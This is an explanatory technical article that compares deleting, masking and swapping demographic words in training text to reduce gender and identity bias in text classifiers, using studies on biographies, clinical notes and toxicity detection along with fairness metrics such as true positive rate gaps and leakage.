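# Deleting, masking or swapping demographic words in training text: three ways to reduce bias compared

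## What the three edits do to a sentence and how their effects are measured

A text classifier is a program that labels pieces of writing, such as a forum comment as "toxic" or "harmless", or a professional biography as "surgeon" or "nurse". Developers train it on texts that are already correctly labeled, and it adjusts its internal weights until its labels mostly match the given ones. Those texts contain many demographic words, which are words or short phrases that state or strongly imply a person's group, such as "she", "Muslim" or a first name. When a group and a label often occur together, the classifier learns the association and applies it to new people.

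Some methods of reducing bias change the training text rather than the model. A script can delete the demographic words, replace each one with a fixed placeholder such as [NAME], or swap each one for another word from the same category, so that "she" becomes "he". These edits take little work and are easy to explain, but they change a sentence in quite different ways.

### How "she" becomes evidence about a job

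Researchers in 2026 still use Bias in Bios, a dataset of 397,340 English biographies. To build it, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (*Bias in Bios*, 2019) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that open with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which range from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. The median biography is 72 tokens (roughly, words) long. The first sentence names the person's job, and the classifier has to predict that job from the rest of the biography. The researchers determined each person's gender from pronouns, so the dataset has only two gender labels.

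Men and women are spread unevenly over these occupations. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data, 14.6% of surgeons are women. Suppose a training set contains biographies of 1,000 surgeons, 146 of them women, and 1,000 nurses, 900 of them women (the nurse figure is invented for this example). If "she" occurs in every woman's biography and in no man's, it appears in 900 nurses' biographies and 146 surgeons', so its presence multiplies the odds of "nurse" by about six. A classifier that weighs each word separately will learn a weight of roughly that size, which will count against every female surgeon it later classifies. Training does not distinguish "she", which is only correlated with nursing in this data, from words that describe the work.

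De-Arteaga and colleagues found this effect when they removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the other gender words for their opposites. The predictions of their simplest classifier, a "bag of words" that records only which words occur, changed for 5.5% of the biographies. The figure was 12.2% for a classifier built on averaged word embeddings (lists of numbers that encode how words are used) and 4.6% for a recurrent neural network, which processes words in order.

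Modern language models are pretrained on a large general corpus and then often fine-tuned on a smaller set for one task. Edits can be made to either set of text, or to the input when the model is used. *Rewriting History* (2025) edits the pretraining corpus by swapping pronouns in documents that mention stereotyped professions. Editing the fine-tuning set takes far fewer resources, but it leaves in place whatever the model learned in pretraining. An employer edits the input when it removes names from résumés before a model scores them. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on such résumés in *Small Changes, Big Impact*.

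Removing gender words from the training text but not from the input may make a model rely more on those words. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained their neural network on biographies without gender words and then gave it biographies that still contained them. The network put much more weight on "she" than a network trained on the unedited text did. The researchers attribute this to the word embeddings, which came from ordinary web text and already held information about "she".

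### One sentence, edited three ways

The choice between the three edits goes back to a 2021 paper on clinical notes, *Interpretable bias mitigation for textual data*. In it, Minot, Cheney and colleagues deleted gendered words and named two alternatives they had not tried: "redaction with a generic token or randomly swapping n-grams" of the same category. (An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a 1-gram is a single word.) They chose deletion because it was simple and because they cared more about removing bias than about keeping sentences intact. They also called for a comparison of the replacement techniques.

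The alternatives came from privacy research. *Privacy Guarantees for De-identifying Text Transformations* (Adelani, Davody and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of hiding names, places and times in dialogue. Edits that protect privacy don't necessarily reduce bias. Changing "Nancy" to "Alice" protects Nancy's privacy, but the model can still infer that the person is a woman. A swap hides gender only if it draws from a category that includes both men's and women's names.

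Here is what happens to the sentence "She finished her residency, and her husband cared for the children."

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Deletion, pronouns only | Finished residency, and husband cared for the children. |
| Deletion, pronouns and "husband" | Finished residency, and cared for the children. |
| Generic placeholder | [IDENTITY] finished [IDENTITY] residency, and [IDENTITY] [IDENTITY] cared for the children. |
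| Typed placeholder | [PRONOUN] finished [PRONOUN] residency, and [PRONOUN] [SPOUSE] cared for the children. |
| Paired swap | He finished his residency, and his wife cared for the children. |
| Random swap (one possible draw) | She finished his residency, and his daughter cared for the children. |

Deleting all four gendered words changes who cared for the children from the husband to the doctor. Whether this happens depends on the word list. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the first name and eleven pronouns and titles, but not "husband". Minot and colleagues chose words by how unevenly each one appears in notes about men and about women, and "husband" ranked near the top. The more thorough list removes more gender information but distorts the sentence more. A bag-of-words classifier would not detect the change of subject because it ignores word order, but a model that uses word order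 might.

Unlike deletion, masking keeps the demographic word's place in the sentence by putting a placeholder there. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) calls the use of a generic token "blindness". With this token, a reader can tell that some person did the caring but not which one. A typed placeholder names the category of the word it replaced, so it shows that the word referred to a spouse without revealing the gender. No person would write either version, and few sentences like them appear in the ordinary prose used to pretrain a model.

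Swapping produces fluent English, at least when the words change in matched pairs. The paired swap keeps everyone's role, but it makes the sentence false about the people it describes, and in this example it turns an unstereotyped household into a stereotyped one. Random swaps can break pronoun agreement, and in this example the random swap puts a daughter in charge of the children.

How a developer uses the swapped text matters as much. If the developer replaces every biography in the invented training set with its swapped copy, 900 of the nurses become "he" and the classifier learns the reverse association. The association disappears if the developer adds the swapped copies to the originals (augmentation) or replaces about half of the originals with their swapped copies (a form of substitution), because "she" and "he" then occur equally often in each occupation.

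### Fairness through unawareness

Deletion and placeholders both rely on fairness through unawareness, the idea that a model cannot use information it isn't given. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines an algorithm as fair in this sense if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes such as sex or race. If A stands for the protected attributes and X for all other recorded attributes, any prediction that depends on X alone meets the definition. Swapping takes a slightly different approach, leaving gendered words in the text but trying to make them uninformative.

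The idea developed around tabular data. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) describe a lender that predicts repayment from age, gender and credit score, and becomes "unaware" by dropping the gender column. Companies publicly defend their decisions this way. When couples who used the Apple Card noticed that the wives had much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on factors like gender.

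The defence is weak even for tables. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls unawareness ineffective because of "redundant encodings", other columns from which a model can work out the missing one. Kusner and colleagues describe an insurer that prices policies by whether the car is red. Aggressive drivers like red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges by colour will overcharge them, so in this example leaving race out creates unfairness that did not exist before.

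The definition is also harder to apply to free text than to a table. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) extends it to text by requiring a model to give the same output for a text X and for X∖A, the same text with the group words removed. A table is still usable without its gender column, but the sentence about the residency had gender in four of its eleven words, and removing them changed the story. Anthis and colleagues make the same point with a sentence about a traveller, Alice, who "grew up in Portugal" and therefore found a South American trip easy. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and replacing it with "a country" leaves the reader not knowing why the trip was easy.

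There is also no complete list of words to delete. De-Arteaga and colleagues plotted how strongly every word in their biographies correlates with gender, and concluded that deleting all the correlated ones would not be feasible. Minot and colleagues, who deleted words themselves, concede that unawareness does not "neatly translate" to unstructured text. Anthis and colleagues go further and call unawareness impossible for large language models, but their argument depends on the breadth of what such models have to read and do. A classifier with one narrow task can do without many more words, and how much deleting them helps has to be measured.

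### True positive rate gap

The true positive rate is the share of true cases that a classifier gets right: of all the women who are surgeons, what fraction does it label "surgeon"? The true positive rate gap is the difference in that share between two groups. With Y for the true occupation and Ŷ for the predicted one, the gap for occupation y is

$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{woman},\, Y=y) \;-\; P(\hat{Y}=y \mid \text{man},\, Y=y)$$

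The bag-of-words classifier of De-Arteaga and colleagues, trained on unedited biographies, correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap (women minus men) of −16.5 percentage points. In a group of 1,000 surgeons that included 146 women, it would identify about 606 men and 80 women. A recruiter who relied on the classifier would therefore start from a pool that was 11.6% women, compared with 14.6% in the profession.

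Each occupation has its own gap, and a plain average can hide them. Gaps of +10 for nurses and −10 for surgeons average to zero. Researchers therefore often report the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap and comes to 10 here. The two summaries can differ widely. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) reports an overall gap of 6.05 points and a root mean square gap of 28.50 for the language model Llama 3.1 on a reduced version of Bias in Bios.

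Some papers use "gap" to mean something other than the true positive rate gap. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) runs 16 open language models on 30,000 of the biographies and compares the whole distribution of predicted occupations for men with the distribution for women. Men and women in the dataset hold different jobs, so a classifier that made no mistakes would score above zero on that comparison, even though its true positive rate gap would be zero.

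### Counterfactual gap

The counterfactual gap is the average change in a model's output when only the demographic word in the input changes. Garg and colleagues define it for a sentence x as

$$\text{gap}(x) = \frac{1}{|\Phi(x)|}\sum_{x' \in \Phi(x)} |f(x) - f(x')|$$

where f is the model's score and Φ(x) is the set of versions of x with another identity word put in. Their unedited toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. If "straight" is the only substitute, the gap is 0.96. Add an invented second substitute that scores 10%, and the gap is the average of 0.96 and 0.88, or 0.92. The figure for a dataset is the average over all sentences that contain a listed word.

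A low counterfactual gap does not always mean that a model has learned less bias. If a script puts the same placeholder into both sentences, they become identical and must receive the same score, so the gap is zero for every word on the list, whatever the model has learned about the people concerned. The same holds for deletion. Garg and colleagues note that a blinded model may still discriminate through other signals that go with the identity word. The two gaps can therefore differ, because one is measured by changing a single word and the other by comparing real groups of people whose texts vary in many ways.

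A zero gap can be the wrong result. A good toxicity classifier should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such a pair an asymmetric counterfactual. They expected fewer of these pairs among harmless comments, so they focused their analysis on comments that human raters had judged non-toxic.

Tests of this type are still used on large language models. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) reports on 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions with the same qualifications but different cues to gender and race. The models' mean salary estimate was higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and recruiter role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. These are signed differences between averages, so increases and decreases for individual résumés can cancel out. The formula above counts both because it uses absolute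 values.

### Leakage and the Matthews correlation coefficient

Leakage is how well a classifier trained to predict the demographic trait can still do so from the edited text or from a model's internal representation of it. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, count a trait as leaked if such a classifier beats chance on examples it was not trained on. They test on balanced data, with equal numbers of examples from each group under each label. If men instead wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women 80% of the negative ones, a classifier that could detect only sentiment would guess gender correctly 80% of the time. Balancing the data removes that shortcut and puts chance at 50%.

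De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and titles from their biographies, then trained classifiers to predict gender on a balanced sample. The bag-of-words classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. They beat chance by using the remaining words, including proxy words, which are not themselves demographic but occur more often in texts about one group.

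A leakage figure is a minimum, because a better classifier might extract more. Elazar and Goldberg trained a model to hide the author's race from a built-in adversarial classifier, whose final accuracy was 49.0%, no better than guessing. A new classifier of the same design, trained afterwards on the same representations, reached 56.0%. Leakage shows that the information is available, but it doesn't prove harm, because a model may not use that information.

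Recent studies have found that résumés can still reveal gender after names are removed. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German résumés for male and female names, then removed the names and neutralised the gendered job titles. Simple classifiers could still reliably tell the two sets apart. Tan and colleagues found that language models could identify gender from résumés without names, with no training for the task. Their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) were between 0.911 and 0.980. This is close to a worst case because the researchers had added stereotyped hobbies and activities to the résumés.

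When the groups differ in size, plain accuracy misleads. Take 100 patient notes, 90 about men and 10 about women. A program that always answers "man" is 90% accurate and has detected nothing. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend a measure that corrects for this:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

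TP and TN count the correct answers for the two groups, and FP and FN count the two kinds of error. The coefficient is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for chance and −1 when every answer is wrong. The program that always answers "man" scores 0. A classifier that correctly labels 45 of 50 notes about women and 45 of 50 about men is also 90% accurate, but its coefficient is (45 × 45 − 5 × 5) / 2,500, or 0.8.

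Minot and colleagues report leakage as a Matthews coefficient, while De-Arteaga and colleagues report accuracy. When both groups are the same size and have the same error rate, the coefficient equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so an accuracy of 65.5% corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.31.

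## The case for deleting demographic words

Deletion is the easiest of the three edits to carry out. Typed placeholders require a developer to sort the demographic words into categories, and paired swaps require a counterpart for each word. Many words that reveal a person's gender, such as "hysterectomy", have no counterpart, but a script can delete them as easily as it deletes "she". The script that Minot and colleagues used on clinical notes replaces each listed word with a space.

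The whole intervention is a list of plain English words, so a doctor or a patient can read it and object to an entry. Most methods that alter a model's internal numbers can't be inspected this way. Because the script deletes the words before training, the same edited text can also be used to train whatever model a hospital or a recruiter prefers.

Minot and colleagues, who accepted broken sentences in order to remove bias, describe deletion as an extreme case of text editing. This makes it a stress test of how much a classifier relies on demographic words. If the classifier can still recognise heart failure in notes with those words deleted, the words contributed little to the diagnosis.

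De-Arteaga and colleagues compare deleting names and pronouns to the curtain that many orchestras use at auditions so that the panel cannot see who is playing. They note that the curtain significantly improved orchestras' gender diversity. The panel could still hear the candidates' shoes, however, so orchestras also rolled out a carpet or asked candidates to take their shoes off. An advocate of deletion can argue that the equivalent of the carpet is a longer list of words to delete, which leaves the question of how to choose them.

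### A fixed list of names, pronouns and titles

The simplest way to choose which words to delete is to list them in advance, based on their meaning. In a 2019 experiment on biographies, De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the person's first name and the words "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They trained each of three occupation classifiers once on the full text and once on the edited text.

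Overall accuracy stayed "roughly the same". The true positive rate gaps shrank but remained very large for some occupations. The researchers compared each occupation's gap with the percentage of women in it. A strong positive correlation means that the classifier misses women most often in jobs where women are rare, and men most often where men are rare.

| Classifier (2019) | Correlation, full text | Correlation, after deletion |
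|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Deletion weakened the pattern but did not eliminate it. The correlations don't show how large the gaps are, because halving every gap would leave the correlation unchanged.

*Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) is a better source for the size of the effect. It repeated the deletion with a somewhat longer list, using a classifier built on GloVe, a set of ready-made word embeddings. Deletion cut the true positive rate gap from 9.1 to 7.0 percentage points, a little under a quarter, and lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 80.4%. The same study also tested removing gender information from the embeddings instead of changing the text. The stronger version of that method reduced the gap about as much, to 6.9 points, and lowered accuracy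 by only 0.1 points. The milder version raised the gap to 11.9 points. Deletion did narrow the gap, but even in 2019 another method could do so with less loss of accuracy.

*What's in a Name?* (2019) offers some indirect support for deletion. It tested methods that change the training objective instead of the text. One of them lowered the root mean square gender gap on the unedited biographies from 17.3 to 16.5 points. The improvements were even smaller on biographies with names and pronouns deleted, probably because, according to the researchers, deletion had already removed most of the information about gender and race.

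De-Arteaga and colleagues found that a classifier could still guess gender from the edited biographies about two times in three, and they wanted to know which words it was using. They trained a neural network to predict gender from the edited biographies. The network gives each word an attention weight, which indicates how much the word counts towards the prediction. When they added up the weights for each word, "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female" had the highest totals in run after run.

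They then looked at how much weight the occupation classifier put on the same words. A network trained without names and pronouns put more weight on "women" in every occupation than one trained on the full text. The shift was smaller for "husband" and "wife". When the gender words that are easiest to use are removed, the network seems to rely more on the next easiest. But it also gave weight to "women" in occupations with little or no gap, so a classifier can use gender information without treating the two groups unequally.

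These five words, which De-Arteaga and colleagues call proxies, all state a gender outright. They are demographic words that the twelve-item list missed, and a longer list could include them. Part of what the experiment found is therefore a failure of that list, not of deletion in general.

The gender gaps that remain after deletion could still do harm if employers used such a classifier repeatedly. De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated this by using the people the classifier correctly identified in one round as the candidate pool for the next. The under-represented gender became steadily rarer over ten rounds. This effect requires only a gap in the same direction as the existing imbalance, and the correlations after deletion show that such gaps remained.

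A developer can lengthen the list of words to delete automatically. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) started from biographies that had already gone through the standard deletion. A classifier could still predict gender from a model's internal representation of them with 68.8% accuracy, down from 90.7%. The researchers trained a simple bag-of-words model to predict gender from these biographies, deleted the words with the largest weights for each gender regardless of their meaning, and repeated the cycle.

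### Ranking words by how unevenly they occur

Minot and colleagues rank every word by how differently it occurs in notes about women and notes about men, instead of using a hand-written list. They argue that the words that reveal gender depend on the type of text. To show this, they compare their ranking with one from BERT, a general-purpose language model from 2018. The BERT ranking orders words by how closely the model's embeddings associate them with plainly gendered words such as "she" and "gentleman".

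| Word | Rank by BERT's associations | Rank by use in hospital notes |
|---|---|---|
| grandmother | 4 | 3,517 |
| cervical | 7 | 18,374 |
| husband | 860 | 4 |
| Flomax | 10,891 | 11 |
| hypothyroidism | 17,831 | 12 |

Someone who relies on general knowledge to choose which words to delete might well include "grandmother" for no benefit and would probably never think of Flomax, a drug that doctors often prescribe for prostate trouble and kidney stones. Men and women both have grandmothers, so the word is a weak clue to the patient's sex. "Cervical" can refer to the neck as well as the cervix, and it is almost equally common in men's and women's notes. "Husband" usually appears because a patient's spouse gave the doctor some information.

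Unlike a fixed list, the ranking can pick out words that reflect biological facts as well as stereotypes, because it measures only how unevenly words are used. Hypothyroidism, for example, is more common in women, and a doctor would want the word to stay in the notes.

#### The formula

The ranking uses rank-turbulence divergence, which Dodds, Minot and colleagues (2020) developed in *Allotaxonometry and rank-turbulence divergence* to compare any two ranked lists, from baby names to company values. The calculation starts by counting the words in women's notes and men's notes separately and ranking each set by frequency, with the most frequent word at rank 1. Words with equal counts get the average of the places they occupy, so "breasts", "teenager" and "biggest" all have rank 21,172.5 in the men's notes. A word that occurs in only one set shares last place in the other.

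Ranks work better than raw counts here because the women's notes contain only 43% of all the words. Most words would have lower counts in those notes even if doctors wrote about everyone the same way.

Each word τ then gets a score from its two ranks, r₁ and r₂:

$$\delta D_{\tau} = \frac{\alpha+1}{\alpha}\left|\frac{1}{r_{1}^{\,\alpha}}-\frac{1}{r_{2}^{\,\alpha}}\right|^{1/(\alpha+1)}$$

The core of the formula is the difference between 1/r₁ and 1/r₂. Dodds and colleagues began with that difference alone and found that it favoured very common words too much. Moving from rank 1 to rank 2 changes 1/r by 0.5, while moving from rank 1,000 to 2,000 changes it by 0.0005. Raising the ranks to a power α lets the user adjust how strongly the score favours common words. The fraction in front and the outer exponent keep the score finite when α is close to zero.

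Minot and colleagues set α to 1/3. The fraction in front then equals 4, the outer exponent equals 3/4, and raising a rank to the power α means taking its cube root. Here is the calculation for "wife" and "coronary":

| Step | "wife" | "coronary" |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in women's notes | 5,545 | 560 |
| Rank in men's notes | 245.5 | 349 |
| 1 ÷ cube root of women's rank | 0.0565 | 0.1213 |
| 1 ÷ cube root of men's rank | 0.1597 | 0.1420 |
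| Difference | 0.1032 | 0.0207 |
| Difference to the power 3/4 | 0.1821 | 0.0546 |
| Multiplied by 4 | **0.73** | **0.22** |

"Wife" scores a little over three times as high as "coronary". A word with the same rank in both sets, such as "is" (24th in each), scores zero no matter how common it is.

The choice of α strongly affects the scores. As α approaches zero, the score becomes the logarithm of the ratio between the two ranks, and "wife" would score 6.6 times as high as "coronary". As α grows without limit, only the better of the two ranks counts, and "wife" would score only 1.4 times as high. Lower settings therefore favor rare words with very lopsided use, while higher settings favor common words. Dodds and colleagues picked 1/3 for one of their examples by looking at the resulting word list, and Minot and colleagues confirmed by eye that it suited their notes, but nobody has derived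 the value from a theory.

Dodds and colleagues also divide every score by a constant, so the total lies between 0 for identical rankings and 1 for two texts with no words in common. Minot and colleagues leave the constant out of their formula. This does not affect the deletion, because dividing every score by the same number changes neither the order of the words nor any word's share of the total. *A suite of allotaxonometric tools for the comparison of complex systems* (St-Onge, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) describes Matlab, JavaScript and Python tools for computing the measure.

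#### From scores to deletions

The trimming procedure turns the scores into a list of words to delete:

1. Sort all the words from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the list and keep a running total of the scores, as a share of the sum of all scores.
3. Choose a threshold, such as 10%, and mark every word above the point where the running total reaches it.
4. Replace every marked word with a space in every note.

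Suppose a corpus had only four words, with scores of 5, 3, 1 and 1. The running total would be 50%, 80%, 90% and 100%, so a threshold of 80% would delete the first two words. Deleting the highest-scoring words first removes as few different words as possible for a given share of the divergence. The user also has only the threshold to adjust, which Minot and colleagues count among the method's advantages because a hospital can choose its own compromise between hiding gender and keeping information.

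In the hospital notes, 268 words account for the first 10%, and pronouns contribute most. Minot and colleagues also publish a ranking that evidently leaves out pronouns, with "wife" first, "prostate" fifth, "breast" sixth, "osteoporosis" thirteenth and "coronary" eighteenth. So even the lightest setting in their algorithm deletes "coronary" from the notes of heart patients.

The ranking gets noisier further down. "Beef" ranks about 1,355th, far above thousands of words with an obvious medical meaning. This is probably due to chance, since the word is rare in both sets and a few extra mentions can shift its rank by thousands of places. The formula does not test whether a difference could be accidental, and Minot and colleagues acknowledge that some of the ranking may reflect overfitting to one dataset.

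### Results on intensive-care notes

The main test used nursing notes, physicians' notes and discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of records from 46,520 intensive-care patients, 26,121 of them men. Minot and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and Clinical BERT, a version with further training on medical text, to predict the patient's gender and to detect each of the ten most common diagnoses. No hospital would need the gender prediction, but it measures leakage directly.

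On the unedited notes, both models predicted gender with a Matthews coefficient above 0.9. Deleting the first 268 words lowered the coefficient to about 0.2. If men and women were equally numerous and equally easy to classify, accuracy would have fallen from at least 95% to about 60%. Many further deletions lowered the coefficient only slightly, and it reached zero only when the deletions covered nearly 80% of the divergence.

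The first step of deletion hardly changed the diagnosis classifiers' performance. For atrial fibrillation in men, the coefficient was 0.48 both before and after. In six of the ten conditions, Minot and colleagues had to delete the words behind roughly 80% of the divergence before performance fell noticeably. At the maximum setting, most classifiers had lost between 5% and 40% of their original coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.50 would have fallen to between 0.30 and 0.48.

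The classifier for urinary tract infections lost all of its performance. It had started as the weakest of the ten, with a score of about 0.2, so its absolute loss was far smaller than the one for gender. Urinary tract infection was also the only one of the ten conditions with more female than male patients. Minot and colleagues suggest that anatomical differences between the sexes may be involved, in which case the words that indicate the infection would also indicate the patient's sex.

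To check whether the damage fell mainly on conditions typical of one gender, the researchers trained a simpler word-counting classifier on 123 diagnoses and deleted the words behind half of the divergence. Most diagnoses were relatively unaffected, and the changes had little to do with the share of women among the patients.

It is unclear what "maximum" means in these results. A figure caption in the March 2021 preprint puts it at 70% of the divergence, while the text discusses results at 80%. Minot and colleagues published the study in *ACM Transactions on Computing for Healthcare* in 2022, and a revised version is a chapter of Minot's doctoral dissertation, *Gauge against the machine* (2022). The chapter's main figures match the preprint's, but it still gives both percentages, and the settings in one of its charts stop at 59.9%. The results for the first 10%, which make the best case for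 deletion, don't depend on which maximum is correct.

Raising the threshold far above 10% doesn't seem worthwhile. The notes keep roughly their original length up to a threshold of about 30%, but above that many shrink drastically. The classifiers may have performed as well as they did partly because they read at most 512 tokens per note. Many notes are longer than that, so deleting words near the beginning would have let the classifiers read more of the later text.

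Two features of the design probably make the method look better than it is. First, Minot and colleagues ranked the words on the whole collection before splitting it into training and test notes, so the list was partly fitted to the notes later used to test it. Second, they measured how well a model can guess gender, not whether the diagnosis classifiers made more mistakes about women than about men. In the dissertation, Minot calls this measure "potential bias" and says that it concerns precursors to bias, not harm to patients.

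Clinical notes may also be unusually easy to clean. Minot and colleagues found that most of the gendered language in the notes was everyday vocabulary, while the diagnoses depended mainly on technical terms. They caution that their technique might work less well where these two kinds of language overlap more.

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, used 709,000 résumés from IT firms whose applicants had reported their own gender. They deleted gender-predictive words in successive rounds, then trained a screening algorithm on the remaining text. Deletion removed much of the gender information, but after a certain point the algorithm got worse. Deletion still hid gender better than removing the gender component from word embeddings, which was not effective at all.

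More recently, *GenWriter* (Soundararajan and Delany, 2025) reduced gender cues by rewriting the training biographies rather than deleting words from them. The method cut gender bias in occupation classification by 89% for nurses and 62% for surgeons while maintaining accuracy. Rewriting with a language model alone cut bias by only 44% and 12%, with some loss of accuracy. The full method's reductions are much larger than those in the 2019 deletion experiments, although the studies used different classifiers and measures. Rewriting is also harder to check than deletion. A reviewer can read a list of 268 deleted words in a few minutes, but would have to compare whole biographies to check a rewritten corpus.

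### Gender prediction recovers with longer training

Minot and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on about 1,300 notes from n2c2, a collection other researchers had assembled for work on removing patients' identities. This time they used a fixed list of about 20 hand-picked words (their appendix shows 18), including "she", "he", "woman", "gentleman", "Mrs" and "Mr". They fine-tuned the models to predict gender, first for one epoch (a single pass through the training notes) and then for ten.

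| Model | Full text, 1 epoch | Words deleted, 1 epoch | Words deleted, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.94 | −0.06 | 0.88 |
| Clinical BERT | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

Neither model could predict gender better than chance after one epoch, which made the deletion look completely successful, but after ten epochs BERT had recovered nearly all of its ability to do so.

The short, hand-picked list left many clues to gender in the text. In the full n2c2 notes, the most unevenly used words include "husband", "breast", "prostate", "mammogram", "Pap" (from the cervical smear test) and "PSA" (a blood test for prostate cancer), none of which was on the list. A model can learn to predict gender in one pass when the text contains "she" and "he", but without them it has to combine many weaker clues, each found in only some of the notes, and that takes longer. One epoch was also very short. The models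 processed 48 notes for each update of their weights, so 1,300 notes allowed at most 27 updates.

Someone who had stopped after the first epoch would have concluded that deleting 20 words was enough. Leakage figures are only minimums, so the better-known result from MIMIC-III is open to the same doubt. That study's list was more than ten times as long and included many of the medical clues that the short one missed, so its effect may well hold up better. But Minot and colleagues report no comparison of shorter and longer training on those notes, so it is hard to know how far the coefficient of 0.2 would have risen with longer training.

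## The case for replacing demographic words with placeholders

Deleting "Muslims" from the comment "Muslims are welcome here" leaves a sentence without a subject. Replacing the word with a placeholder gives "[IDENTITY] are welcome here", which keeps the subject and lets a classifier detect that the writer mentioned a group of people, though not which one. This is a sensible compromise for a forum moderator, because people who attack a group usually name it, so a mention is some evidence that a comment is an attack.

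Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, choose placeholders for similar reasons when they edit the prompts of large language models. They object that deletion changes a sentence's syntax and the model's pattern of attention (how strongly it connects each word with the others), and that swapping introduces a new group. Language models also use each word's position, so the method replaces a three-token name with three placeholders to keep every later word where it was.

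Placeholders also don't introduce false statements, as paired swaps can. For example, "[PRONOUN] finished [PRONOUN] residency" is vague but true. However, placeholders reduce accuracy on some language-understanding tasks.

### How much a placeholder gives away

Placeholders differ in how much information they keep. Here are five ways to edit "Fatima told Ruth that she is proud to be Muslim."

| Replacement | Result |
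|---|---|
| Generic token | [IDENTITY] told [IDENTITY] that [IDENTITY] is proud to be [IDENTITY]. |
| Typed placeholders | [NAME] told [NAME] that [PRONOUN] is proud to be [RELIGION]. |
| Part-of-speech tags | NOUN told NOUN that PRONOUN is proud to be ADJECTIVE. |
| Numbered persons and neutral pronouns | person1 told person2 that they is proud to be Muslim. |
| Broader term from a dictionary, for "Muslim" only | Fatima told Ruth that she is proud to be person. |

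A generic token hides the most information. A classifier given only [IDENTITY] can't treat Muslims differently from Christians, or a religion differently from a nationality. Typed placeholders also hide which religion a comment mentions, but they still show that it mentions a religion, so a model could learn that comments containing [RELIGION] are often hateful.

Numbered placeholders such as "Person 1" make clear who is who, which matters in a long document about several people. Neutral words such as "they" are also useful because a pretrained model has already learned them. But a script that only replaces pronouns won't change the verb to match, and "they" can be ambiguous when the text mentions several people.

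Deciding which words to mask is a separate problem from deciding what to replace them with. In *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations*, Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019) illustrate typed placeholders with an insult aimed at an Indian man who owns a Ferrari. They replace "Indian" with a nationality tag and "Ferrari" with a car tag. They leave "guy" and "he" in place, even though they list gender among the attributes a classifier should ignore.

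### A single token in a toxicity classifier

Garg and colleagues tested the generic token in 2018 with convolutional networks, classifiers that detect patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. They trained the networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments to recognise toxic ones, those rude or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

The researchers used a list of 50 identity terms that others had compiled. They applied the methods to 35 single words and held back 12 to see whether any benefit extended to words the methods hadn't handled. The remaining three terms were two-word phrases, which a script that replaces one word at a time can't mask.

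They compared three methods with an ordinary classifier:

- **The token.** A script replaces each of the 35 words with the same IDENTITY token.
- **Added examples.** The training set gains copies of its comments with other identity words put in, under the original labels.
- **The loss term.** The text stays as it is, but training penalises the classifier for scoring a comment and its swapped copy differently.

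The third method, which Garg and colleagues call counterfactual logit pairing, minimises

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{x} |g(x) - g(x')|$$

J is the usual penalty for a wrong label, and g(x) is the classifier's log odds that comment x is toxic. The script makes x′ by replacing each identity word in x with a different one chosen at random. The ordinary classifier scores "Some people are gay" at 98% and "Some people are straight" at 2%. These scores are log odds of about 3.9 and −3.9, so the pair would add 7.8 × λ to the total. A larger λ increases the penalty for unequal scores.

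Garg and colleagues trained each version ten times and averaged the results. They measured fairness on comments from a different forum, where identity words were more common. They measured the counterfactual gap only on comments of up to ten tokens, because a substituted word is more likely to make sense in a short comment. The first two rows below cover non-toxic comments.

| Measure (2018, convolutional networks) | Ordinary | Token | Added examples | Loss term, λ = 5 |
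|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual gap, 35 training words | 0.140 | 0.000 | 0.127 | 0.002 |
| Counterfactual gap, held-out words | 0.091 | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.076 |
| True positive rate gap | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.083 | 0.112 |
| True negative rate gap | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.065 | 0.041 |

Replacing demographic words with a placeholder token makes the gap zero by construction, because sentences that differ only in those words become identical. Adding examples barely helped on real comments, and it widened the gap on harmless sentences built from templates from 0.180 to 0.226.

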